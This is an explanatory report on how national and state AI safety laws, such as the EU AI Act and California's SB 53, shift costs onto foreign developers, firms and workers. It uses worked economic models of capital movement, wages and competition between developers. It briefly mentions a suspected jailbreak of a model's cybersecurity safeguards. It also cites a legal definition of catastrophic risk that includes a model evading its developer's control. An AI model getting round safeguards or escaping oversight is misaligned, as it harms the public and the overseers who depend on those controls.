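# How national AI safety regulation affects foreign firms and workers, and which international coalitions follow

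## What do AI safety rules require, what do they cost, and whom can they affect abroad?

AI safety regulation places legal duties on companies building advanced AI in order to reduce severe harm. These rules can require a company to test a model, pay for an audit, tighten its security, report incidents, or refrain from training or releasing a model. Most current requirements apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Individual countries and US states write their own rules, but the developers sell and raise money worldwide, so some of a national rule's costs and benefits fall on people in other countries.

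On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the concern was a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do in certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Firms abroad that had built on Fable 5 lost access overnight, as did their workers who used it. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including, Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

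The next day, a Chinese competitor, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power could run it, and advertised borderless access. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an opinion piece by Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), treats the release as a reply to the order. But training a large model takes longer than a day, so the order could have changed only the timing and marketing of the release. Commerce lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to Observer. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the loss of trust among foreign customers to last longer, which is plausible but unproven.

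The order was an export control with a safety motive, so it is an unusual example, but any costly safety rule can affect the same parties. Economists use three terms to describe these effects. Mobile capital is investment that can go to another country when returns are higher there, such as money, chips and data centres not yet built. Immobile labour means workers who stay where they are when wages or rules change, as most do. Incidence means who bears a cost after prices, wages and investment have adjusted, which often differs from who must legally pay. If Illinois makes a developer buy an audit and the developer raises its prices, a customer such as a bank in Madrid pays for part of the audit. Owners of mobile capital can usually avoid a cost by moving their investment, so much of the cost tends to fall on those who cannot leave.

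AI complements workers if more of it raises demand for their labour, and substitutes for them if more of it lowers that demand. A coding assistant complements programmers if cheaper software leads firms to order much more of it, but substitutes for them if firms order the same amount and hire fewer people. A rule that makes AI scarcer therefore hurts programmers if AI complements them and protects them if AI substitutes for them. Leakage is the part of a regulated activity that moves to, or grows in, places without the rule, as when a customer switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 in June.

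### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires all companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and comply with copyright rules, though free and open-source models that pose no "systemic risk" are exempt from the documentation duties, according to the European think tank interface. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic that goes into training), its provider must also evaluate it, attack it deliberately to find weaknesses, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This threshold is low by current standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it, and both are now well behind the frontier.

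CSET also finds the Act vague on what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. A voluntary code of practice fills the gap, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* lists the code's reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

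California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable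 schedule, and protect whistleblowers. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The California law's cost also depends on what it doesn't require. It sets no level of risk above which releasing a model is illegal, and no regulator has to approve a model. A company writes its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that later policy can use.

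New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. It shortens the reporting window to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with a new state office. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislators also passed an audit requirement but dropped it in negotiation, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company followed the Act and its own framework, so a company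 with a weak framework could pass.

No federal statute of this kind exists. Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that include audits, pre-release evaluations and shutdown mechanisms, but none had become law by late November. Existing federal arrangements are voluntary. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for further safety legislation on 18 November. The state's rules may well get stricter as a result.

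China requires every public-facing generative AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before deployment. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers. This evidence calls for some caution because their article uses China as its main example in arguing that regulation does not slow a country down. The filings show that the procedure exists and that companies get through it, but they show little about how hard the assessment is or how much of it concerns catastrophic risk rather than political control of content. Still, China formally requires a check before release, which the American state laws do not.

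### Paperwork, delay and prohibition

A safety rule can cost a developer money by requiring work (evaluations, documents, reports), by delaying training or release, or by forbidding something outright. Published estimates cover almost entirely the cost of the required work.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate. It covers the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumes five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries (€362,500), an outside evaluation (€101,162), and documentation plus a quality-management system (€360,000). The total is about €0.82 million, or 1.34 percent of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the same items cost about €1.41 million, or 0.07 percent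 of the investment. The investment is about 33 times larger for the second model, but the compliance cost is less than twice as high.

The exact percentages are open to doubt, partly because The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules. Its near-flat cost curve assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power lengthens internal evaluation by a third, and it leaves out the safety testing that companies already did. The denominator, total development cost, is also high because it includes the full purchase price of chips that the developer goes on to use for other models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that counts only the wear on the hardware for each model, finds that staff make up 29 to 49 percent of development cost, compared with 9 percent in The Future Society's figures for GPT-4. A rough correction that applies Epoch AI's proportions to The Future Society's staff cost for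 GPT-4 lowers the total cost from €457 million to between €84 million and €143 million. This raises the compliance share from 0.22 percent to about 1 percent, which is still small.

American estimates point the same way. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed for frontier developers under President Biden. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade associations replied that this was far too low. One technology executive put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500, although her company handles cryptocurrency payments for shops and was unlikely to be subject to the rule. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours as if they were compliance officers, and they answered 280, 380 and 1,140. He concludes that official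 figures are probably too optimistic. The chatbot exercise is weak evidence for that, and he calls all the estimates "heroic". US government auditors, whom he cites, found burden estimates wrong in both directions. But even 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers. Even the executive's top figure is under 0.2 percent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the full state duties can apply to a company.

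So compliance work is a minor expense for a frontier developer, and the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change that. It's a different matter further down the chain. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a single "high-risk" system under the AI Act, the category that includes software for hiring, would cost roughly $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that. A start-up with $3 million in sales would spend a fifth of a year's revenue on the first step. (The EU has since postponed these particular duties to December 2027.)

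A delay can leave hardware idle and hold up sales. The Future Society's model at 10^26 FLOP needs about €1.94 billion of chips and other hardware. If that cost is spread over four years, each idle day costs about €1.3 million, nearly as much as the entire compliance bill for the model. This is closer to an upper limit, because a developer would normally use the machines to serve customers of its existing models. A new model that would earn $500 million a year brings in about $42 million a month, but a month's delay would not lose all of that, since part would arrive later and part would come from the older model anyway. Even after these discounts, a delay of some weeks can cost many times more than the paperwork.

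The present American state laws cause hardly any delay directly, because they let a company publish its report when it releases the model. China requires a filing before release, which must take some time. The Future Society assumed that the evaluation under the European rules takes between three months and a little over five, but a company can do much of it while it is still finishing the model.

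Bans are rarer, and they can cost a firm up to its entire profit from the banned activity. Illinois forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so in practice the ban works as a filing requirement. The draft federal bill that Anthropic sent to Congress, one of several competing proposals, would go further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The June order remains the clearest example of an actual ban on a frontier model, and it was issued without a statute written for that purpose. Observer's commentary makes the reasonable point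 that a company can plan around a demanding law more easily than around a power that an official may use at any time.

The three costs fall differently on large and small firms. Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so they burden small firms more, which is presumably why California and its imitators exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the compliance work. The European threshold depends only on computing power, so a well-funded start-up with almost no revenue can cross it. More companies will cross the American computing threshold too. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. The costs of delay and prohibition grow with scale, because a bigger developer has more idle hardware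 and more sales to lose. The exception is a small company about to run out of cash, which may not survive a delay that a large rival would barely notice.

### Where a model is developed and where it is sold

A country can require an expensive safety test for every AI model that companies train on its territory, or for every model that they sell there. The first rule is development-based. A developer can avoid it by training elsewhere, and foreign rivals that train abroad never face it. The second is a sales-based rule, also called a market-access condition. It applies to foreign and domestic developers alike, wherever they train their models, and they can avoid it only by not selling in that country.

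The EU's rules depend on whether a model is sold in the EU. AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, points out that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before market release, so an accident in a European laboratory with an unreleased model might break none of these rules. The American state laws also impose duties on internal use, which apply before any sale. Crowell & Moring conclude that these laws cover a company based anywhere once people in one of the three states can use its models, which in practice includes all the leading labs.

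| Rule | Model developed abroad and sold here | Model developed here and kept in-house | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Generally outside | AI Data & Analytics Network; Huijts |
| California SB 53 | Covered, on a law firm's reading | Covered, including risks from internal use | Crowell & Moring; AGORA |
| Illinois Act | Covered if deployed or operated in the state | Covered if developed in the state | Illinois General Assembly |
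| China's assessment and filing | Covered if offered to the public | No filing before public deployment | Graylin and Rosenwasser |

New York's approach is similar to Illinois's. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, and the location of a company's headquarters does not alone determine whether the law covers it, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

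AI safety rules that set conditions for market access can legally apply to companies abroad, but they work best on those with business to lose in that market. California defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which on its face includes publishing open weights. A Beijing lab that published open weights and met the law's size thresholds would have to provide California with a safety framework and incident reports. If the lab had no office, staff or bank account in the United States, the state's attorney general would struggle to collect a $1 million penalty.

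The June order restricted whom one American developer, Anthropic, could serve. It was not a test for developers on American soil or a condition for selling to Americans. Its effects abroad resembled those of a development-based rule in the most important respect, because it burdened Anthropic but not Z.ai.

### Who is affected abroad

Foreign rival developers are affected most directly, and whether they gain or lose depends largely on who must comply. A rule that binds only the regulating country's own developers raises their costs but not those of their foreign competitors. A market-access condition raises costs for every developer that sells in the country, and the fixed costs hurt smaller foreign entrants most.

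AI-using firms, which buy AI services to produce something else, have almost no direct duties under the frontier laws. The National Law Review's guide says that buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a regulated developer in New York. These firms can still be affected through prices, late or missing products (as in June), and contracts. Tam already advises business customers to check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties. Baker Botts suggests that they talk to their AI suppliers about testing, incident reporting and security, because it expects these practices to shape future contracts. A foreign firm could find American safety terms in its contract even if no American law covers it.

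If a country's AI safety rules push data-centre investment elsewhere, the money goes to landowners, utilities and treasuries in the places that host the data centres instead. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite about $725 billion of spending on AI infrastructure by the biggest cloud companies in 2026, so a rule that shifted one percent of it across a border would bring another country over $7 billion of construction. Residents there may gain tax revenue but also pay more for electricity. New York's legislature passed a statewide data-centre moratorium in June 2026, which suggests that communities don't always want such investment.

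Investors in a regulated developer may live in any country. Those who already hold shares when a costly rule arrives take the loss, because the share price falls to reflect the rule's cost. People who buy afterwards pay the lower price and can expect an ordinary return. Being able to move capital elsewhere therefore protects new investment much better than investment already made.

AI safety rules can directly affect a small group of foreign workers, those employed by AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser say up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, and infer that the June order locked out most of the labs' engineers. They overstate the order's reach, since many foreign-born engineers have become citizens. The much larger group who never work for an AI company are affected by how much AI their employers can get, whether it complements or replaces them,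 and where investors build.

The last group is people exposed to an accident, which may include everyone. An engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on software used worldwide would spread beyond the state that failed to prevent it. If a California rule prevents one, people in Nigeria and Japan benefit without paying. They benefit less from the law's reporting rules. SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Foreign governments are not on that list and can see only the companies' published frameworks, which the companies may redact, and, from 2027, an annual summary without names.

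## What happens to wages and profits when one country regulates and capital can move?

A safety rule in one country can change the pay of people abroad who have never used the regulated AI, because investors may respond by building elsewhere. A small economic model illustrates this response with invented numbers, so its percentages are not forecasts for any real country.

In this example, two countries, Home and Abroad, are identical until Home adopts a safety requirement. Workers stay in their own country. Investors put AI capital (chips, data centres and the models that run on them) wherever it earns the most after costs. Home's requirement uses up 10 percent of what AI capital earns in Home. That is a heavy burden compared with the paperwork under current laws, which costs a frontier developer around 1 percent of its investment or less. It is closer to the effect of a rule that keeps a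 developer's products off the market for five weeks of every year. The requirement is development-based, so investors can avoid it by building Abroad.

### If AI complements workers

Suppose first that AI makes workers more productive. Each country's output is

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is the country's AI capital and L is its number of workers. Each country has 100 workers, and the world has 200 units of capital. If firms compete for both, this formula gives workers two thirds of output and capital owners one third. Before the rule, each country has 100 units of capital and produces 100 units of output, of which 66.7 go to wages and 33.3 to capital owners.

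A unit of capital earns (1/3) × (L/K)^(2/3), so it earns less in a country that already has a lot of capital per worker. Once the rule takes effect, investors in Home keep only 90 percent of these earnings, and they start moving capital Abroad. Capital becomes scarcer in Home, which raises what each remaining unit earns, and more plentiful Abroad, which lowers what each unit earns there. Investors stop moving capital when it earns the same in both countries after the cost of the rule:

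0.9 × (100/K_home)^(2/3) = (100/K_abroad)^(2/3)

Abroad therefore has (1/0.9)^(3/2), or about 1.17, times as much capital as Home. Of the 200 units in total, Home has 92.1 and Abroad has 107.9.

The wage is (2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3), so it rises where capital arrives and falls where capital leaves. Home wages fall by 2.7 percent and foreign wages rise by 2.6 percent. Capital owners earn 4.9 percent less on each unit of capital in both countries. Even an investor Abroad who has never owned anything in Home loses, because capital arriving from Home competes with hers.

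In units of output, the rule uses up 3.2. Capital owners worldwide lose 3.3, Home's workers lose 1.8 and foreign workers gain 1.7. So capital owners as a group pay for the whole rule, and on top of that the movement of capital shifts income from Home's workers to foreign workers. (The losses add up to slightly more than the cost of the rule because some capital now sits where it produces less.)

### If AI substitutes for workers

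Now suppose that AI does the same work as people. Each country's output is

output = T^(1/3) × (L + M)^(2/3)

where M is mobile AI capital and T is an asset that cannot leave, such as land, a port or a brand that only local customers know. Adding L and M together means that one unit of AI does exactly one worker's job. Each country has 100 units of T and 100 workers. The world has 100 units of M, with 50 in each country before the rule.

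A worker and a unit of AI earn the same amount, (2/3) × (T/(L + M))^(1/3). After Home adopts its rule, AI capital moves until

0.9 × (100/(100 + M_home))^(1/3) = (100/(100 + M_abroad))^(1/3)

The workforce of people and machines must then be (1/0.9)^3, or about 1.37, times as large Abroad as in Home. The two workforces add up to 300, so Home's is 126.5 and Abroad's is 173.5. Each includes 100 people, which leaves about 26 units of AI in Home and 74 Abroad.

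Almost half of Home's AI leaves, compared with 8 percent of its capital when AI complements workers. The AI that moves Abroad joins a workforce that already includes 100 people, so its earnings fall slowly as more arrives, and a lot has to move before investors are again indifferent between the two countries.

Foreign workers now compete with about 24 more machine workers, and their wages fall by 4.7 percent. Home's workers face less competition and earn 5.8 percent more. Owners of immobile assets Abroad gain 10.2 percent, because the same land or port now has more labor to work it, while their counterparts in Home lose 10.7 percent.

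| Group | Income change if AI complements workers | Income change if AI substitutes for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in Home | −2.7% | +5.8% |
| Workers Abroad | +2.6% | −4.7% |
| Owners of mobile AI capital, in both countries | −4.9% | −4.7% |
| Owners of immobile assets in Home | (none in the model) | −10.7% |
| Owners of immobile assets Abroad | (none in the model) | +10.2% |

### Why foreign workers and businesses swap places

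AI capital moves Abroad whether AI complements workers or substitutes for them. If it complements them, the inflow raises the value of foreign workers and lowers the value of the capital that foreign firms already own. If it substitutes for them, foreign workers become easier to replace, and the firms that employ them pay less for both human and AI labour. Foreign workers and firms therefore have opposing interests in both cases, with workers gaining in the first and firms in the second.

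The swap depends partly on who counts as a business. The complement case has no immobile asset, so its only business owners are people who own mobile capital. If a third ingredient, land, took a quarter of the workers' share of output in that case, the arriving capital would raise foreign land income by the same 2.6 percent as foreign wages. Owners of mobile AI capital would then lose in both cases and owners of immobile assets Abroad would gain in both, while only workers would gain in one case and lose in the other. A foreign hotel chain mostly owns things that can't move, so it can gain from a rule that costs a foreign cloud company money.

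Real AI falls somewhere between a perfect substitute for workers and a simple complement, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 3 means that when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of AI, firms use about 3 percent more AI per worker. In a version of the substitute case where AI and people can only partly replace each other, more AI raises wages if the elasticity is below 3 and lowers them if it is above 3. This threshold comes from the exponent of 1/3 on the immobile asset, so it would be different in another model. But the result suggests that AI can replace workers in many tasks and still raise their pay overall, as long as the replacement is far from perfect.

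The gains and losses Abroad nearly cancel out. If people Abroad own half of the world's AI capital, their total income rises by 0.06 percent when AI complements workers and by 0.24 percent when it substitutes for them. A government Abroad that looked only at national income might therefore barely notice Home's rule, even if its workers and investors disagreed strongly about it. Different ownership can change this result. In the complement case, if Home's residents owned all the AI capital, Abroad would gain 1.7 percent of its output, because its workers would earn more and its residents would have no AI capital income to lose. If people Abroad owned all of it, Abroad would lose 1.6 percent.

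### What economists know about who pays a tax on capital

A safety requirement that takes a share of capital's earnings works much like a tax on corporate profits, and economists have argued for more than sixty years about who ultimately pays that tax. Arnold Harberger gave the classic answer in 1962, for an economy closed to the rest of the world. A tax on corporations drives capital into businesses that don't pay it, such as housing and farming, and lowers returns there too. Using figures he thought reasonable for the United States, he found that capital owners as a group bore the whole tax and wages didn't change.

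*International Burdens of the Corporate Income Tax* (2006), by Randolph, then an economist at the Congressional Budget Office, examines what happens when capital can also leave the country. It builds on a later model by Harberger, with two countries and five industries in each. As in the illustration above, the world's total capital is fixed and workers cannot emigrate. The country with the tax produces 30 percent of world output. A tax that initially raises corporations' cost of capital by 6.25 percent drives 2 percent of that country's capital abroad. Wages fall by 1.1 percent at home and rise by 0.25 percent in the other country.

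Home workers then bear a loss equal to 73.7 percent of the tax revenue, and home capital owners bear one equal to 32.5 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the tax also wastes some output and landowners gain a little. Foreign capital owners lose an amount equal to a little over 70 percent of the revenue, and foreign workers and landowners together gain exactly as much. Capital owners worldwide still bear approximately the whole tax in Randolph's model, as they did in Harberger's 1962 model, but workers at home now lose about as much as workers abroad gain.

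The simpler model gives almost the same answer. When AI complements workers and Home has 30 percent of the world's workers and capital instead of half, Home's workers bear 77 percent of the cost of the rule. Its capital owners bear 31 percent if they own 30 percent of the world's capital. The close agreement between such different models suggests that the result depends mainly on the assumptions they share, which are that world capital is fixed, investors can move capital and workers stay, and much less on the number of industries.

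The effects depend heavily on the size of the regulating country. The table shows them for the same 10 percent cost when AI complements workers.

| Home's share of the world economy | Home wages | Foreign wages | Return to capital owners everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | −5.1% | No change | No change |
| 30% | −3.7% | +1.5% | −2.9% |
| 50% | −2.7% | +2.6% | −4.9% |
| 70% | −1.7% | +3.7% | −6.9% |

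A very small country cannot affect what investors earn elsewhere, so its own workers bear the whole cost of its regulation. A country with most of the world's AI capital can't shift the cost onto its workers so easily, because its investors have few other places to go. A strict rule in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, is probably closest to this second case. A rule in a small European country would look more like the first.

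The comparison between a tax and a safety rule is limited in two ways. First, a government can use the revenue from a tax on capital to compensate workers whose wages fall. Under a safety rule, the money goes to auditors and idle machines, so the government would have to fund any compensation from another source. Second, frontier AI products have few close substitutes, so much of the cost can shift to foreign customers. Randolph cites a 2006 study by Jane Gravelle and Kent Smetters in which home workers bear about 73 percent of a corporate tax if buyers readily switch between home and foreign goods. If buyers switch less readily, at a rate that Gravelle and Smetters considered reasonable, home workers bear only 21 percent and people in other countries bear a net 49 percent. If American AI has no good foreign alternative, an American safety rule could therefore leave Abroad worse off as a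 whole, which can't happen in the two-country model when people Abroad own half of the capital.

### What if world capital is not fixed?

The foreign effects depend heavily on the assumption that the world has a fixed amount of AI capital. Suppose instead that investors require a certain return and build less when they can't get it. In the complement case, Home's capital falls from 100 to 85 units and Home wages fall by 5.1 percent, but no capital moves Abroad and foreign wages stay the same. In the substitute case, Home's AI falls from 50 to 9 units and Home wages rise by 11 percent, again with no effect on anyone Abroad.

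The assumption that total capital is fixed is more accurate over a year or two, when factories can't produce many more chips and investors mostly decide where to put existing ones. Over ten years, a costly rule in a large country would probably lead investors to build less AI capital in total. The gains and losses Abroad would then shrink, and the effects in Home would grow. Randolph leaves out changes in saving for simplicity, so his figures share this weakness.

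The model also assumes that AI affects wages only in the country where the machines are, which isn't true when a firm rents AI over the internet from another continent.

### What if capital cannot move freely?

If no capital could leave Home, capital owners there would absorb the full 10 percent cost and wages would not change in either country. If half as much capital moves as in the complement case, wages fall by 1.3 percent in Home and rise by 1.3 percent Abroad, while owners of capital lose 7.6 percent in Home and 2.5 percent Abroad. In practice, the owners of existing data centres would bear most of the cost at first, and wages in Home would start to fall as investors placed new projects elsewhere.

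*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models what happens when politics makes investment across borders harder. It divides the world into an AI-advanced country (Home) and an AI-lagging one (Foreign). Households pay an extra cost to hold foreign assets. This cost rises with the political distance between the countries, measured from 0 to 1. The paper measures welfare by how much lifetime consumption people would give up to avoid the cost. Because the model covers political friction rather than safety rules, its results don't directly apply to testing or audits.

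| Political distance | AI and labour "complements": Home | Foreign | AI and labour "substitutes": Home | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.3) | +0.08% | −0.92% | −0.21% | −1.35% |
| High (0.6) | −0.31% | −1.99% | −0.83% | −3.79% |
| Extreme (0.9) | −0.74% | −3.32% | −1.86% | −6.48% |

In Toledo and Montes-Rojas's results, Foreign always loses and always does worse than Home. Foreign needs capital from Home to catch up, and its firms can borrow less against what they own, so they cut investment and hiring sooner when money gets tight. If both countries have the same AI share and borrowing limits, Home's gain of 0.08 percent becomes a loss of 0.42 percent, and Foreign loses the same amount. Toledo and Montes-Rojas also use Mexico's political distances to model a third bloc that stays on good terms with both sides. In the "substitutes" case, this bloc gains 0.51 percent at moderate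 distance and 0.72 percent at a distance of 0.5, but almost nothing when the split is extreme.

Foreign workers gained in the complement case above because Home's rule pushed capital towards them, but the friction in this newer model keeps capital from reaching them. A safety measure that stopped AI or investment from crossing a border, as the US export order did in June, would resemble this friction more than an audit requirement would.

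Toledo and Montes-Rojas also use "complements" and "substitutes" differently from the two-country model. They call AI a substitute when the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but in their production formula, more AI capital raises the value of an extra worker at any finite elasticity. AI therefore complements labour in the two-country model's sense even in their "substitutes" case, so their results don't cover the case where more AI lowers wages.

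The sizes of the welfare losses deserve little confidence. Toledo and Montes-Rojas say the friction almost quadruples between moderate and extreme distance, from 0.013 to 0.048, but their own formula and estimates give 0.0104 and 0.0107, a rise of 3 percent. They also report that each wealth quintile of Home's households loses between 0.50 and 1.25 percent in the moderate "substitutes" case, although their loss for Home as a whole is only 0.21 percent. The idea that countries short of AI capital suffer most when it can't reach them is sensible, and it follows fairly directly from how Toledo and Montes-Rojas set up the two countries.

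### Rules that people want for their benefits

So far Home's rule has had only costs, so nobody would adopt it. The best-known theory of how governments weigh such a rule against lost investment comes from environmental economics. Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), studied local governments that compete for capital to raise wages and also set environmental standards. They found that competition need not lead to weak standards. If all residents are workers with the same interests, and the majority decides, each government leaves capital untaxed and sets the standard that is best for society.

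The clearest explanation of the model is a later summary in the appendix to *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001). In the model, each place is too small to affect what investors earn elsewhere. A stricter pollution limit makes capital less productive there, so some of it leaves and wages fall. But the residents who lose wages also breathe the cleaner air, so they tighten the limit until a little more clean air is worth exactly the output they give up for it. A looser limit would attract capital, but the higher wages would not make up for the dirtier air.

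This result breaks down if a government depends on taxing capital. A company that leaves takes away tax revenue as well as wages, so the government has a reason to set the standard too low. The result can also break down if residents have different interests, as Oates and Schwab point out. In a town of workers and pensioners, for example, the pensioners get the cleaner air but have no wages to lose, so they want a stricter limit than the workers do. Whichever group has the majority can ignore the other's costs or benefits.

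With AI, wage earners could be on either side of this conflict. If AI complements them, they lose pay when Home regulates and will want a weaker rule than a pensioner with no investments in AI. If AI substitutes for them, the rule raises their wages by 5.8 percent, and they might support it even if it did nothing for safety. In that case, owners of land and other immobile assets in Home would lose 10.7 percent and have the strongest reason to object. A majority vote could therefore produce a rule that is too weak or too strict, depending on how AI affects wages.

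Oates and Schwab also assume that the benefit of a standard stays in the place that adopts it. Oates contrasts this with problems such as climate change, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever someone emits it, and concludes that these need a global solution. A severe AI accident could also do harm across borders. Home pays most of the cost of its rule but gets only part of the benefit, so a government that cares only about its own residents will choose a weaker rule than would be best for the world.

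### How a lower accident risk can outweigh lost income

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI accident would halve everyone's income for ten years and that the chance of one is 3 percent a year. Lowering that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 10, or 5 percent of a year's income, to each person in both countries. This calculation ignores any deaths, which would make the benefit larger, and overstates the benefit by counting income ten years from now as fully as income today.

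If Home's rule lowers the chance from 3 percent to 2 percent, the benefit of 5 percent slightly exceeds both the 4.7 percent that foreign workers lose when AI replaces them and the 4.9 percent that capital owners lose when AI complements workers. Owners of immobile assets in Home, who lose 10.7 percent if AI replaces workers, would still be worse off. Foreign workers whose wages rise would gain from both the higher wages and the lower chance.

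A rule that costs 10 percent of the return on AI capital only makes sense if it prevents accidents that cause far more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold above which California's law counts a single incident as a catastrophe. The world's yearly income is over $100 trillion, so preventing one $1 billion accident a year would be worth about 0.001 percent of that income.

Leakage also reduces the safety benefit. Suppose that every unit of AI capital contributes equally to the risk and that Home's rule halves the risk from each unit in Home. If no capital moved, the world's risk would fall by 25 percent. With the capital movements calculated earlier, it falls by 23 percent when AI complements workers and by only 13 percent when AI substitutes for them. In the first case, the yearly chance of an accident drops from 3 percent to about 2.3 percent. This is worth 3.5 percent of income, enough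 to make up for the 2.7 percent pay cut of Home's workers. In the second case, the chance drops only to about 2.6 percent, which is worth 2 percent of income, less than half of the 4.7 percent that foreign workers lose.

Home's rule can make the world less safe if a unit of AI Abroad is sufficiently riskier than a unit in Home was before the rule. The threshold is about 1.6 times as risky when AI substitutes for workers and about 6.8 times when AI complements them, because much less capital moves in the second case. Real risk is probably less evenly spread, since a few of the most capable models may account for most of it. Where the developers of those models go could then matter more than where thousands of ordinary data centres go.

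A cheaper rule does much better on this test. If a requirement halves the risk in Home but uses up only 1 percent of the return on AI capital, only about two units of AI leave Home, and foreign workers in the substitute case lose about 0.5 percent of their wages. The world's risk falls by 24 percent, which is worth 3.6 percent of income to each foreign worker. Foreign workers would have good reason to welcome the rule despite the lower pay, provided a rule this cheap can halve the risk.

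## Which foreign firms gain when another country regulates its AI developers?

In the two-country model, firms owned capital or land and did not compete for customers. AI developers do compete for customers, so a rule that raises one developer's costs can send business to a foreign rival. The same rule can hurt a foreign bank that buys AI from either developer. Foreign firms therefore have no common interest in another country's safety rules.

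### Rival developers and their customers

Suppose two developers, one in Home and one abroad, sell the same AI service in one market. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs either developer 40 to supply. Each developer chooses how much to sell, taking the other's output as given (economists call this Cournot competition). A developer with unit cost c whose rival has unit cost d sells (100 − 2c + d)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. When both costs are 40, each developer sells 20 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 400.

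Now Home adopts a rule that raises only its own developer's cost, to 44. The home developer sells 17.3 units and its profit falls to about 300. The foreign rival sells 21.3 units at a slightly higher price, and its profit rises to about 455. If the rule instead covers every seller in the market, both developers' costs rise to 44 and each earns about 348.

| | No rule | Rule on the home developer only | Rule on every seller |
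|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Home developer's profit | 400 | 300 | 348 |
| Foreign developer's profit | 400 | 455 | 348 |
| Benefit to AI-using firms, after paying | 800 | 748 | 697 |

AI-using firms lose whether the rule covers only Home's developer or all developers. They lose about twice as much when it covers all of them, because every supplier then bears the extra cost and none holds the price down. The foreign developer wants Home to regulate only Home's developer, while the home developer, if it must accept a rule, wants the rule to cover its rival too.

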